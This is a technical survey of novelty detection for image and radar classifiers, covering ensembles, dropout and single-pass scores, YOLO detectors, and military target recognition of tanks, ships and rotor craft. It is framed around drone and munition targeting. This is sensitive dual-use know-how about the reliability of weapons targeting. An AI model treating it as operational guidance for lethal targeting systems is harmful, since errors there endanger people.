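More computation does not reliably make a novelty detector more accurate. Full ensembles usually beat a single network. In recent image tests, however, the gain is small, and switching between single-pass scores often changes the results more. In one test of a small object detector, Monte Carlo dropout and a cut-down ensemble did worse than the detector's own confidence.

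### Ensembles against single networks

Older studies gave good reasons to expect that methods needing less compute would be worse. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested several methods on increasingly corrupted images. Every method's uncertainty estimates became less reliable as the corruption increased, but deep ensembles performed best on most measures, and an ensemble of about five networks seemed to be enough. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tested networks trained to estimate their uncertainty in a single pass, a group that includes DUQ and SNGP. These networks detected novel inputs well, but their confidence became a poor guide to their accuracy once conditions changed.

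More recent tests measure how much an ensemble improves novelty detection itself. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, trained a large 1,000-class image classifier three times and compared one copy with all three together. They used the same collections of novel photographs as Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD benchmark. They appear to count novel images as positives, as OpenOOD does, so FPR95 in this table is the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold catches 95 percent of novel ones.

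| Design | Near AUROC | Near FPR95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.780 | 63.1% | 0.908 | 37.9% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.788 | 61.7% | 0.921 | 33.1% |
| Packed ensemble | 0.764 | 65.6% | 0.898 | 38.6% |
| MIMO | 0.781 | 62.8% | 0.891 | 42.3% |

For near novelty, the ensemble tripled the computation but reduced false flags only from 63 to 62 in every hundred familiar images. A drone could not use either detector at that threshold, because at 30 frames per second it would raise about 19 false flags a second. The ensemble helped more with far novelty. MIMO, which trains one network to make several predictions at once, was slightly better than the ordinary network on near novelty and worse on far novelty. The packed ensemble was worse on both.

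The choice of single-pass score can matter more than the number of networks. Zhang and colleagues tested about 20 scores on a smaller classifier with the same 1,000 classes. Replacing the softmax score with ReAct, which limits unusually large feature values, raised AUROC from 0.852 to 0.937 for far novelty and from 0.760 to 0.774 for near novelty. Both gains are larger than the ensemble's, but the comparison is rough because the classifiers differ.

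No score was best on every task. With ten classes, the nearest-neighbour score had the highest near-novelty AUROC (0.906) of the scores that work with an already trained network, while ReAct (0.871) did worse than softmax (0.880). With 1,000 classes, the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC was only 0.711, well below softmax's. A drone detector has few classes, like the ten-class task, but its images are larger and more varied than that task's, so neither result applies to it directly.

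Slower methods also did worse than simple ones. ODIN takes about four times as long as a single pass, but on the ten-class task its far-novelty AUROC was 0.880, compared with 0.907 for softmax. The gap is wider in FPR95. *RankOOD* (2025), which lists the same AUROC values, gives an FPR95 of 57.6 percent for ODIN and 31.7 percent for softmax. If these figures follow OpenOOD's convention, ODIN would flag nearly twice as many familiar images as novel as softmax would.

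### Missed objects per hundred

Hassan and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of novel images a detector misses when its threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar images. On ResNet-50, a 1,000-class network, the energy score had an FPR95 of 57.5 percent and ReAct 30.8 percent. ReAct therefore caught about 27 more of every hundred novel images, with negligible extra computation.

Suppose these rates apply to a drone that examines 1,000 objects, 20 of them novel. The energy score would catch about 9 of the 20, and ReAct about 14. Each would also flag 49 of the 980 familiar objects. Even with ReAct, an operator would receive more than three false flags for every correct one, and the ratio would get worse if novel objects were rarer.

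OpenOOD's version of FPR95 can't be converted this way because it fixes the miss rate at 5%. A designer would need the full curve of results across thresholds to find the miss rate at an acceptable rate of false flags. AUROC averages over that curve, including thresholds that no platform would use.

### Novelty, errors and calibration

Much of the apparent disagreement about which method is best comes from tests that measure different things. A novelty test measures how well a method detects inputs unlike the training data. An error test measures how well it detects the network's wrong answers, which can occur even for a familiar truck in poor light. A calibration test measures how closely confidence matches accuracy across many answers. If a network is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 objects it labels "truck" with a confidence of 0.9 are trucks.

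A method can do well on one of these tests and fail another. A detector that reported a confidence of 0.5 for every object would be perfectly calibrated if half its answers were right, but those scores could not distinguish novel objects from known ones.

Lafage and colleagues measured all three on driving scenes that included novel objects, using a network that assigns a class to every pixel. The errors column gives the share of misclassified pixels among the 80 percent the network was most confident about. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

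| Design | Novelty AUROC | Novelty FPR95 | Errors | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.813 | 57.2% | 1.20% | 0.51% |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 0.832 | 49.3% | 1.72% | 1.52% |
| Packed ensemble of four | 0.826 | 53.0% | 1.19% | 1.91% |
| Ensemble of four | 0.840 | 51.4% | 0.93% | 1.58% |

Dropout improved novelty detection but made the other two results worse. The full ensemble was best at novelty detection by AUROC and best at avoiding errors, but its calibration error was three times that of the single network. Lafage and colleagues attribute the higher calibration error to the way they altered images during training. The single network was the best calibrated and the worst at detecting novelty, so its rank depends on which of these a study measures.

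*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for evaluating novelty detection and error detection together, since a user wants to avoid relying on a wrong answer whatever its cause. Joint evaluation suits a drone that responds to every flag the same way, for example by asking an operator. The cause still matters when fixing the problem, because a familiar truck that the network misreads in poor light calls for a better view or more training on trucks, while an unknown vehicle calls for a new class.

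### A small object detector under changed conditions

*Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection* (Hofstätter, 2025) tested these methods on YOLO11n, a detector about the size of those that small drones carry. Hofstätter started with a version trained on everyday photographs, froze everything except the part that scores classes, and trained that part on street scenes in mostly clear weather. The tests used four other sets of driving images, two with artificial fog or rain and two with varied weather, places or camera angles.

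The plain detector's uncertainty was one minus its confidence. The ensemble had three copies of the class-scoring part, which shared the same frozen layers. Monte Carlo dropout ran that part 15 times. The fourth version used an evidential head. AUROC and FPR95 here measure how well each version's uncertainty separated its wrong detections from its correct ones.

| Version | AUROC | FPR95 | Detection accuracy | Frames per second, GPU | Frames per second, processor |
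|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain detector | 0.901 | 50.9% | 27.8 | 715 | 21.0 |
| Three-part ensemble | 0.827 | 74.0% | 26.4 | 518 | 16.2 |
| Dropout, 15 passes | 0.824 | 71.9% | 27.3 | 213 | 6.8 |
| Evidential head | 0.897 | 52.9% | 27.8 | 718 | 19.0 |

The plain detector had the best uncertainty scores and was fastest on the processor, while dropout cut the frame rate by about two-thirds. After training on a different set of German street scenes, the plain detector again had the highest AUROC, at 0.898, followed by the evidential head at 0.891. The speeds were measured on a data-centre GPU and a 32-core server processor, so a drone's computer would be far slower.

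This is good evidence against adding these particular versions to a small detector, but weaker evidence about novelty. The test images contained no new classes, and Hofstätter notes that unfamiliar classes might have favoured the more elaborate methods. The test also measured how well confidence separates correct detections from wrong ones, which gave the plain detector an advantage because it is trained to make that distinction. The three-part ensemble was not a full ensemble, because its members used identical features.

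Every version also found only about a quarter of the labelled objects, and the uncertainty scores ignore the rest.

Other detectors have given the opposite result. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) tested a detector from the DETR family, which uses a different design from YOLO, and measured PDQ, a score that combines detection accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty estimates. On foggy street scenes, the plain detector scored 9.5, dropout 17.7 and a full ensemble 17.5. Compared with the plain detector, dropout took 1.7 times as long per image and the ensemble took five times as long. Some of this gain in PDQ may have little to do with recognising objects, because the score also rewards estimating the uncertainty in each box's position, which a plain detector does not do.

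Evidential outputs have done better elsewhere, so the YOLO11n result does not show that evidential methods fail in general. *Ev-YOLO* (2026) applied them to the edges of each bounding box instead of its class. The resulting uncertainty estimates identified errors better than the baseline's in every dataset tested, and the advantage grew under changed conditions. However, detection accuracy on familiar images fell moderately.

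A detector can also remain overconfident despite repeated passes. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* tested detectors on familiar kinds of object in unfamiliar styles, such as paintings, cartoons and tattoos. With dropout, the accuracy of YOLOv8x, a large YOLO detector, fell from 49.9 on ordinary photographs to 15.6 on tattoos, but the average entropy of its predictions rose by only 22 percent. For Faster R-CNN, accuracy fell from 27.0 to 6.4 and entropy nearly doubled. The two entropies are not directly comparable, because YOLOv8x scores each class separately, and averaging over dozens of classes that are almost certainly absent hides a change in the few that matter. Even so, a threshold on YOLOv8x's average entropy would have only a small gap with which to separate ordinary photographs from unfamiliar images.

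### Why density models can prefer novel images

A detector that flags images with low densities under a density model can miss novel images, because the model may give them higher densities than familiar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. Such a detector would have accepted the house numbers and flagged the familiar photographs first.

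Part of the reason is that the densest point of a distribution can be very unlike a typical sample. If 1,000 numbers each follow a standard bell curve, the density is highest when all of them are zero, e⁵⁰⁰ times higher than at a typical sample. Yet a random draw will practically never have all its numbers close to zero. Similarly, smooth images often receive high densities because each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours. A density model could therefore assign a higher density to a frame of featureless fog than to a detailed view of the streets it was trained on.

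A more accurate density model does not necessarily detect novelty better. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example in which familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel ones follow a bell curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers has an AUROC of 0.86, because it gives 2 and −2 the same density although 2 is much more likely to be novel. A badly wrong model, centred far below zero, gives lower densities to larger numbers, so it ranks 2 as more novel than −2 and has an AUROC of 0.92.

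The wrong model wins only because the novel numbers happen to lie above the familiar ones. If they were centred on −2, it would do far worse than guessing. What a detector really needs is a comparison between two densities:

novelty = p(x if novel) / p(x if familiar)

A density model supplies only the denominator of this ratio. Li and colleagues saw the same effect with real features from an image classifier. Deliberately making the density model less accurate improved its novelty detection. They also found that a modern diffusion model failed badly when they used its training error as a novelty score.

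Density models can still work on some data. A normalising flow was among the better detectors in the heart-monitor tests when it ran at full precision. A drone designer who chose a density model would have to test it on images simpler than the training data, such as fog, open water or an empty sky, as well as on complicated ones.

### Can a classifier's features reveal novelty?

Li and colleagues make a broader argument that applies to nearly every detector in use. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a softmax or energy score measures whether the network is unsure which class to choose, but neither measures whether the input came from outside the training distribution.

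Their simplest example is a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its training didn't require it to tell dogs from cats, so when they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To measure how often this happens in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody has the novel images beforehand. On a difficult near-novelty test, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 even with features from a very large network trained on images from across the internet. They treat the remaining error as error that no score based on those features could remove.

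They also found that the most useful features depend on what is novel. Choosing the best features for a particular set of novel images improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but features chosen for one set could make detection worse on another.

Scores based on a classifier's output can also make familiar images look novel and novel images look familiar. A classifier may be unsure which object to name in a familiar photograph that contains several. When such photographs served as the familiar images in a near-novelty test, AUROC was only about 0.6. The network was also as confident about pictures of stripes as about familiar objects.

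The same argument applies to ensembles. In principle, training on more familiar data should make an ensemble's members agree more, even though the number of novel objects in the world stays the same. Li and colleagues tested this with an approximate Bayesian last layer on a three-class task. As the training data grew, novelty detection got worse and approached that of a single network. They did not run this test with a full ensemble, whose members can also differ in their features.

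*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) suggests that disagreement between ensemble members need not disappear. Many settings of a large network's weights fit the training data almost equally well but behave differently on other inputs. Quint makes an ensemble from one trained network by randomly changing the weights of one layer, then adjusting the next layer so that the outputs on familiar images stay nearly the same. The members can still disagree on unfamiliar images. But Quint also shows that they can agree on a novel input if the adjustment also works for it. The method mainly saves training and storage, because the platform still has to run the changed layers once for each member.

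A more practical reply is that a score can be useful without measuring novelty itself, as long as the two are correlated. Smoke detectors work this way, because smoke and fire usually occur together. ReAct's far-novelty AUROC of 0.937 shows a similar correlation for many images. The objection is most serious for near novelty, where the armoured vehicle may have the same features as a truck, leaving the score uncorrelated with novelty.

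Designers might try to strengthen the link by fitting a detector to examples of novel vehicles. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, show how misleading that can be. They trained simple detectors on the features of familiar images and several collections of novel ones. They then tested each detector either on new images from a collection it had seen or on a collection they had held back entirely. For comparison, they used a score that needs no novel images:

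S(x) = ln(distance to the nearest class) − ln(variance of the distances to all classes)

On the 1,000-class task, this unfitted score had an AUROC of 0.891. The fitted detector reached 0.989 on image collections used to fit it but only 0.917 on others. With 100 classes, it scored 0.945 on collections used to fit it and 0.747 on others, below the unfitted score's 0.808. Most of the apparent improvement from fitting came from recognising particular image collections. Adjusting a single constant on a separate set of novel examples was safe.

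Lee and Kang's score takes little more computation than a Mahalanobis distance. But a detector with four vehicle classes would have only four distances from which to calculate a variance, so the score's results with 100 or 1,000 classes may not carry over.

Li and colleagues found that training the network itself on examples of novelty improved detection on most of their tests of new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects in changed conditions. A drone using such a network might detect more unknown vehicles but recognise fewer known ones in fog.

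### What still images leave out

These experiments count a detection as correct however long it takes. Suppose a single network misses 35 of every hundred novel objects and an ensemble misses 30. If one in ten of the ensemble's detections comes after the deadline, it detects only 63 objects in time and misses 37, so the single network is the better choice.

Most benchmarks also treat every image as independent. If ReAct misses 31 percent of novel images and a drone sees an unfamiliar vehicle in ten frames, the chance of missing it in all ten is less than one in 100,000 when the misses are independent. The chance stays at 31 percent when the vehicle looks the same in every frame. Real video falls somewhere in between, depending on how much the view changes.

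A new camera can also cause problems because it changes every image without changing what the images show. A detector might flag all of them, or its threshold might no longer give the same error rates. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) tested networks trained on one collection of street scenes on others with different cameras and places. The researchers calculated a Mahalanobis distance from the output at each pixel and rejected pixels with large distances. This greatly reduced errors even on the unfamiliar collections, but it left more of the image unclassified. Their example of a safety requirement was a threshold that kept the error measure below 15 percent while classifying at least half the pixels. A drone could meet such a requirement even if it rejected the pixels that showed the target.

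Benchmark rankings can reverse on a different kind of image. A version of the Mahalanobis method that combines several layers had the lowest near-novelty AUROC in Zhang and colleagues' 1,000-class test, about the same as guessing. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, tested the same method on pictures taken inside the body during surgery and other procedures. It scored 91 for near novelty on a measure of precision, while ViM scored 62, nearest neighbours 39 and dropout 36. One plausible explanation is that early layers pick up differences in cameras and lighting, which vary more between hospitals than between collections of internet photographs. An infrared or low-light camera on a drone could change the ranking again.

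### The score or the network beneath it

A small platform usually loses accuracy in two ways, by using a simple novelty score and by calculating it on a small network. Hassan and colleagues tested the same scores on several classifiers, so the two losses can be separated. The table compares ResNet-50 with MobileNet-v2, which has about a seventh as many weights. It shows the percentage of novel images missed when the threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar ones, averaged over four collections. Catalyst, their method, adjusts a score using statistics from the network's feature maps.

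| Score | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-v2 | Extra misses on the small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 64.8 | 70.5 | 5.7 |
| Energy | 57.5 | 58.9 | 1.4 |
| ReAct | 30.8 | 48.9 | 18.1 |
| Catalyst and ReAct | 17.6 | 29.3 | 11.7 |

The worst combination in the table missed 53 more novel images than the best. Changing the network accounts for 6 to 12 of these and changing the score for 41 to 47, depending on which change comes first. The small network with the best score missed fewer than half as many novel images as the large network with softmax. All four scores need only one pass, so most of the extra misses can be avoided without a larger computer.

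The better scores helped less on the small network. ReAct produced 27 fewer misses than the energy score on ResNet-50 but only 10 fewer on MobileNet-v2. ReAct limits large features, which may suit some networks better than others, so designers would have to test a score on the network they plan to deploy.

For near novelty, where Catalyst helped less and Lafage and colleagues' ensemble hardly helped at all, the main limit is probably the network's features. A larger network may preserve more of the relevant detail, but Li and colleagues found that this improvement comes slowly as networks grow. Training on more classes could help a small detector more directly. If its classes included tracked and wheeled farm vehicles, for example, training would favor features that distinguish tracks from wheels.

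None of these experiments varied both the size of an object detector and the number of passes. Xia and Bouganis varied both in their equal-computation tests, but only for classifiers, which don't draw boxes and so can't miss an object by failing to draw one around it.

Designers can use Li and colleagues' method to check which part of their own detector is at fault. They would collect some images of an unfamiliar vehicle, train a simple classifier to separate its features from those of known trucks, and test it on new images of both. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain the needed information and a better score might use it. If it fails, the designers probably need a different network or different training.

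## Tests on images of military targets

With suitable training, scores that need little computation can separate military vehicles from plainly different images almost perfectly, but they do less well when the novel object is another military vehicle. In one radar test, AUROC was 0.995 for random noise but 0.84 for vehicle types left out of training. In an infrared test, a softmax score did little better than guessing at detecting wheeled vehicles as novel when the network had been trained only on tracked ones.

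### Variants, decoys and camouflage

An unfamiliar military vehicle usually has a lot in common with familiar ones. A new version of a tank may keep the old hull, and crews add cages and extra plates to vehicles already in service. Two ships with hulls and superstructures of similar size can also look alike on radar even if their equipment and purpose are completely different (Bauw, Velasco-Forero and colleagues, 2022, *Near out-of-distribution detection for low-resolution radar micro-Doppler signatures*).

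A network should ideally still recognise a known tank with a cage over its turret, but it should flag a new kind of vehicle. Both could shift the network's features by a similar amount. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) describes radar tests designed around this distinction, in which an algorithm has to cope with "confusers" from outside its training classes and also recognise variants of known targets.

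A novelty score based on the network's features cannot flag a decoy that produces the same features as a real vehicle. A second sensor might help, because an inflatable tank with the right outline on video may not show engine heat in infrared. Camouflage can also hide a vehicle from the object detector, which then produces no bounding box to score.

Navy SBIR's *Robust Maritime Target Recognition* (2023), a US Navy call for ship-recognition software, asks for software that can distinguish similar warships, such as frigates, destroyers and cruisers. It allows the answer "no classification" when the image is too poor for a confident answer, but that would not cover a sharp image of an unfamiliar ship.

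### Vehicles left out of radar training

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path into an image. Most public tests use MSTAR, a US collection of SAR images of ten vehicle types, including tanks, personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers leave some types out of training and treat them as novel.

In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, a US Air Force Research Laboratory study, Inkawhich (2023) treated seven types as known and three as novel, choosing them at random in each run. The features came from a network trained on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90 percent of them showing ships and none from MSTAR. A small classifier on top of this network learned the seven known types from one to 25 images of each.

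Inkawhich trained the classifier both in the ordinary way and with outlier exposure, which uses the unlabelled images as examples of novelty:

loss = L(known image, its class) + 0.5 × L(outlier image, equal probabilities)

L measures how far the network's probabilities are from the desired ones. The novelty score was the largest softmax probability after temperature scaling. The table gives AUROC with 25 training images per type.

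| Novel images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 0.817 | 0.840 |
| Simulated radar images, grass background | 0.525 | 0.872 |
| Simulated radar images, road background | 0.683 | 0.973 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |

With ordinary training, the score worked best on near novelty. It did far worse than guessing on digits and noise, because the network was usually more confident about them than about vehicles. Outlier exposure largely fixed this but raised AUROC for held-out vehicles by only 0.023, leaving it 0.16 lower than for noise and 0.13 lower than for the road images. Training on outliers that are mostly ships probably does little to help the network tell one land vehicle from another.

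In an earlier version of the method, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) altered the outlier images during training to make them harder, and trained the network to remain unsure about them. They report in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* that this nearly doubled detection performance in important settings. Neither version adds computation on the platform.

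Detection performance depends heavily on the number of training images. With one training image per type, Inkawhich's AUROC for held-out vehicles was only 0.56, even with outlier exposure. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained on five MSTAR types and treated the other five as novel. Their score measured how closely an image's features correlated with those of stored training images.

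| Training images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1,784 | 0.92 |
| 893 | 0.90 |
| 448 | 0.81 |
| 180 | 0.73 |
| 90 | 0.53 |

The choice of known vehicles also affected performance. With about 450 training images, swapping the five known types with the five unknown ones lowered AUROC from 0.81 to 0.66. With three known types and seven unknown, AUROC was 0.91. A designer who tested only one of these arrangements could badly misjudge how the detector would perform with other vehicles.

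Lee and Kim attribute part of the difficulty to the SAR images, which are grainy and can show similar echoes from different vehicles. They subtract the features of one image from those of another to cancel the background they share, then score the differences. With all the training images, this raised the AUROC of the distance-based OpenMax score from 0.85 to 0.91 but hardly changed the result for the correlation score.

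### Infrared and visible-light images

In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) worked with the US Army Research Laboratory on visible and thermal images of eight military and civilian vehicle types. They trained on five types and held out three, repeating the test with three random choices of held-out types.

Their method adds a yes-or-no check for each known class. The ordinary classifier picks the most likely class, and that class's check determines whether the object belongs to it. The checks read features that the network has already computed, so the method is still a single-pass detector. With five classes and 512 features, the checks need only about 2,600 weights, but engineers have to train the network together with them. The table gives AUROC at three distances.

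| Distance | Visible, softmax | Visible, class checks | Thermal, softmax | Thermal, class checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.961 | 0.986 | 0.943 | 0.963 |
| 2,000 m | 0.894 | 0.933 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| 3,000 m | 0.897 | 0.920 | 0.861 | 0.875 |

Softmax did well at 1,000 metres, so a score that takes little compute can sometimes work on unfamiliar vehicles. At 3,000 metres its AUROC was 0.06 to 0.08 lower. A distant vehicle covers fewer pixels, and enlarging the crop to suit the network cannot restore the missing detail. The class checks helped at every distance, but at 3,000 metres their advantage was much smaller than the variation between repeated tests. Safaei and colleagues cropped the vehicles using boxes supplied with the images, so the scores do not account for vehicles that an object detector would miss.

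There is less evidence for ships. Ward and colleagues noted in 2021 that few researchers had applied novelty detection to them. In *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, Warner and Patel (2024) tested the class checks on a classifier that separates ships from clutter in satellite photographs. The checks identified unknown images better than OpenMax did.

*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) tests a more computationally demanding method on infrared images from the same Army collection. The method adds a second network, similar in design to the classifier, adjusts the second network's outputs for each class and multiplies them by the classifier's probabilities. The table compares this method with the softmax score of a carefully trained single classifier.

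| Known vehicles | Novel vehicles | Softmax AUROC | AUROC with second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mixed types | Four mixed types | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Tracked | Wheeled | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Wheeled | Tracked | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The last row resembles the earlier armoured-vehicle example, but here the known vehicles included armoured ones. It is unclear why softmax did so much worse in the opposite case. The second network helped in all three tests, which is some of the better evidence that extra computation can improve detection of near novelty.

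Those gains call for some caution. For everyday photographs, the paper's results table gives each of three competing methods the same digits for accuracy and AUROC, such as 78.13 percent and 0.7813, which suggests a copying error. A larger design that used ResNet-18 for both networks also had a lower AUROC on the mixed types, 0.82 compared with 0.90, although its accuracy on known vehicles was slightly higher.

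### Rotor blades seen by radar

Some radars detect aircraft by their motion instead of forming a picture. Rotating blades shift the frequency of the echo in a repeating pattern called a micro-Doppler signature. An air-surveillance radar with a turning antenna records this pattern coarsely because it can send only a few pulses at each target before the antenna turns away.

Bauw and colleagues, who include researchers at the defence company Thales, simulated 3,000 signatures for each of four kinds of craft, which had one, two, four and six blades. They trained each detector on one kind and treated the other three as novel. A person with no expertise could easily tell the four kinds apart, but the detectors did so less reliably. The best of the conventional methods had an AUROC of 0.78. Deep SVDD, the method that did well on the heart monitor, scored 0.83 with a network of only four main layers.

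Adding a few labelled examples of one novel kind, equal to 1 percent of the training set, raised Deep SVDD's AUROC to 0.94. The test data also contained that kind, so some of the gain may come from recognising it rather than from detecting novelty better in general. When the same examples were added as if they were familiar, AUROC fell to 0.81. A military collection with a few mislabelled aircraft could have this problem.

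### When the image changes but the target does not

A vehicle's radar image changes with the radar's downward viewing angle. Inkawhich trained on images taken at 17 degrees and compared the scores of known vehicles at 30 degrees with those of types left out of training. Both groups had low scores that overlapped heavily, so a threshold strict enough to catch most of the new types would also flag most of the known vehicles at 30 degrees. For an aircraft at 1,000 metres, the angle changes from 17 to 30 degrees when the horizontal distance to a vehicle falls from 3.3 to 1.7 kilometres.

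Simulated training images cause a similar difficulty. Measured radar images are expensive, so the Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a set of 1,345 measured MSTAR images, each paired with a simulated image of the same vehicle. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), US Navy and Air Force researchers trained classifiers on the simulated images and tested them on the measured ones. Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised accuracy from 11–26 percent to 73–92 percent.

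They then applied the nearest-neighbour score, with a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of familiar images. The ranges in the table cover four of the 50 networks they trained.

| Test images | Flagged as novel | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, about 30 degrees | 82–96% | 26–81% |

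The score flagged more of the clean simulated images than of the measured ones, although the networks classified the clean images more accurately. At 30 degrees, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate, though that test had only 114 images of two vehicle types. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this score is a poor guide to whether a network can still classify images accurately.

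The most accurate of the four networks misclassified 172 of the 1,345 measured images. The detector flagged 432 images, of which the network had classified 336 correctly and 96 incorrectly. Rejecting all the flagged images would raise accuracy from 87 percent on the full set to 92 percent on the remaining images, but the drone would lose more than three correct answers for every error it avoided. The test contained no new vehicle types, so these figures leave out the benefit of catching an unknown vehicle.

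Results on SAMPLE may be better than a military user could expect. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls the dataset flawed because its simulations match the measured vehicles more exactly than would usually be possible in a real operation. To compensate, the paper randomly varies the simulated resolution, background, sensor noise and target position during training.

Background can mislead a radar classifier as well. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 97,375 images of 40 civilian vehicle models. The box around a typical vehicle covers about an eighth of the image area, so a network has plenty of background to learn from. Snow or wet ground might make a familiar vehicle look novel, while an unfamiliar vehicle on familiar ground might pass as familiar. Randomly dividing the images would hide this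 problem, because the same scenes would appear in both training and testing. The collection therefore also has a test in which the network trains on two simple scenes and is tested on three cluttered ones.

For a known vehicle in an unusual view, a list of possible classes may be more useful than a novelty flag. An operator could act on "T-62 or T-72" in some situations. Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio produce such lists for radar images in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*. The lists are designed so that the user can choose how often they omit the true target. But for a new type of vehicle, a list can be right only if "unknown" is one of the options.

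### Running costs and the missing test

Novelty detection may take less computation on small radar images than on drone video. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) lists a classifier with 118,000 weights that needs 8.9 million operations for a 64-by-64-pixel image, about a thousandth of the operations in a LAF-YOLOv10 pass. An ensemble of five such classifiers would need about 45 million operations per vehicle. These counts exclude forming the radar image and finding vehicles in it, which could take most of the available time.

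The second infrared network could also be practical when few vehicles are in view. Cuellar and colleagues shrank their images to 32 by 32 pixels, and in Luan and colleagues' benchmark, a Jetson Nano took about 6 milliseconds to run ResNet-18 on an image of that size. Ten vehicles might therefore add about 60 milliseconds on that old board. Cuellar and colleagues leave reducing the computation to future work.

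None of the experiments on military targets described here measured a novelty detector's speed or energy use on an onboard computer. Lee and Kim used a desktop computer, and Bauw and colleagues used large GPUs. Kahya, Yavuz and Steinbach (2023), in *Reconstruction-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Short-Range FMCW Radar*, come closer to such a test, but with a civilian indoor radar that distinguishes a walking person from other moving objects. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.907 and a 641-kilobyte encoder. They call it suitable for embedded devices because of its size but do not report its running time.

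Companies already sell such checks. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Sightline Intelligence Demonstrates OOD Classification for Automated Object Detection* describes one in Sightline's real-time video software that filters out objects the model should not classify. The company says this reduces false positives, which is not the same as detecting unfamiliar military vehicles.

No public study appears to combine realistic military targets, the kind of chip that drones or munitions carry, and a measured deadline. There also seem to be no published scores for decoys or improvised armour. Classified tests may exist. The Navy's call requires all processing to run on board the aircraft and includes a planned evaluation on the Navy's own data, but that phase may become classified.

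## Trials on moving robots and aircraft

Few trials have required a novelty detector to respond in time on a moving machine. In the most detailed public account of such a trial, a small robot hit an obstacle in five of 40 runs, each time because the detector responded too late. A drone that can brake or hover can tolerate more delay than a munition, which keeps closing on its target while the detector runs.

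### A robot that braked too late

In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (2021), Yuhas, Feng and colleagues put an autoencoder detector on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot for students and researchers. The detector ran on the processor of a Raspberry Pi 3B+ and used only the encoder to calculate its score. They trained it on 2,350 street photographs and 620 images of the robot's own track. They counted an image as familiar if the lane ahead was clear and as novel if something blocked it.

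The researchers made ten runs with each of four obstacles. In each run they placed the obstacle 70 centimetres ahead of the robot and let the robot drive towards it. A separate program without a neural network kept the robot in its lane. When the novelty score passed a threshold, the software set the wheel speeds to zero. The robot stopped in time in 35 of the 40 runs, and the median stopping distance was 14.5 centimetres.

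In all five collision runs, the detector scored at least one image taken before the impact as novel, but only after the robot had hit the obstacle. These runs would have counted as successes in an accuracy test on the recorded images.

The camera delivered 30 frames a second, while the detector took a median of about 0.54 seconds per image (the paper prints "542sec", evidently meaning milliseconds). About 16 frames arrived for every one the detector scored. The software always took the newest frame and dropped the rest. If an obstacle appeared just after the detector had taken an image, the robot had to wait for that calculation and the next one to finish, which took about 1.1 seconds at the median speed.

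Before each collision, the last two calculations each took longer than the median. In the worst case they took 1.20 and 1.33 seconds, a total of 2.5 seconds. In some collision runs the camera captured a high-scoring image earlier than in runs where the robot stopped, so whether the robot stopped in time depended on how long the calculations took. Yuhas and colleagues point to the operating system as the source of the variation. It was an ordinary version of Linux, which does not guarantee when a program will run. Passing images and motor commands between programs took very little time.

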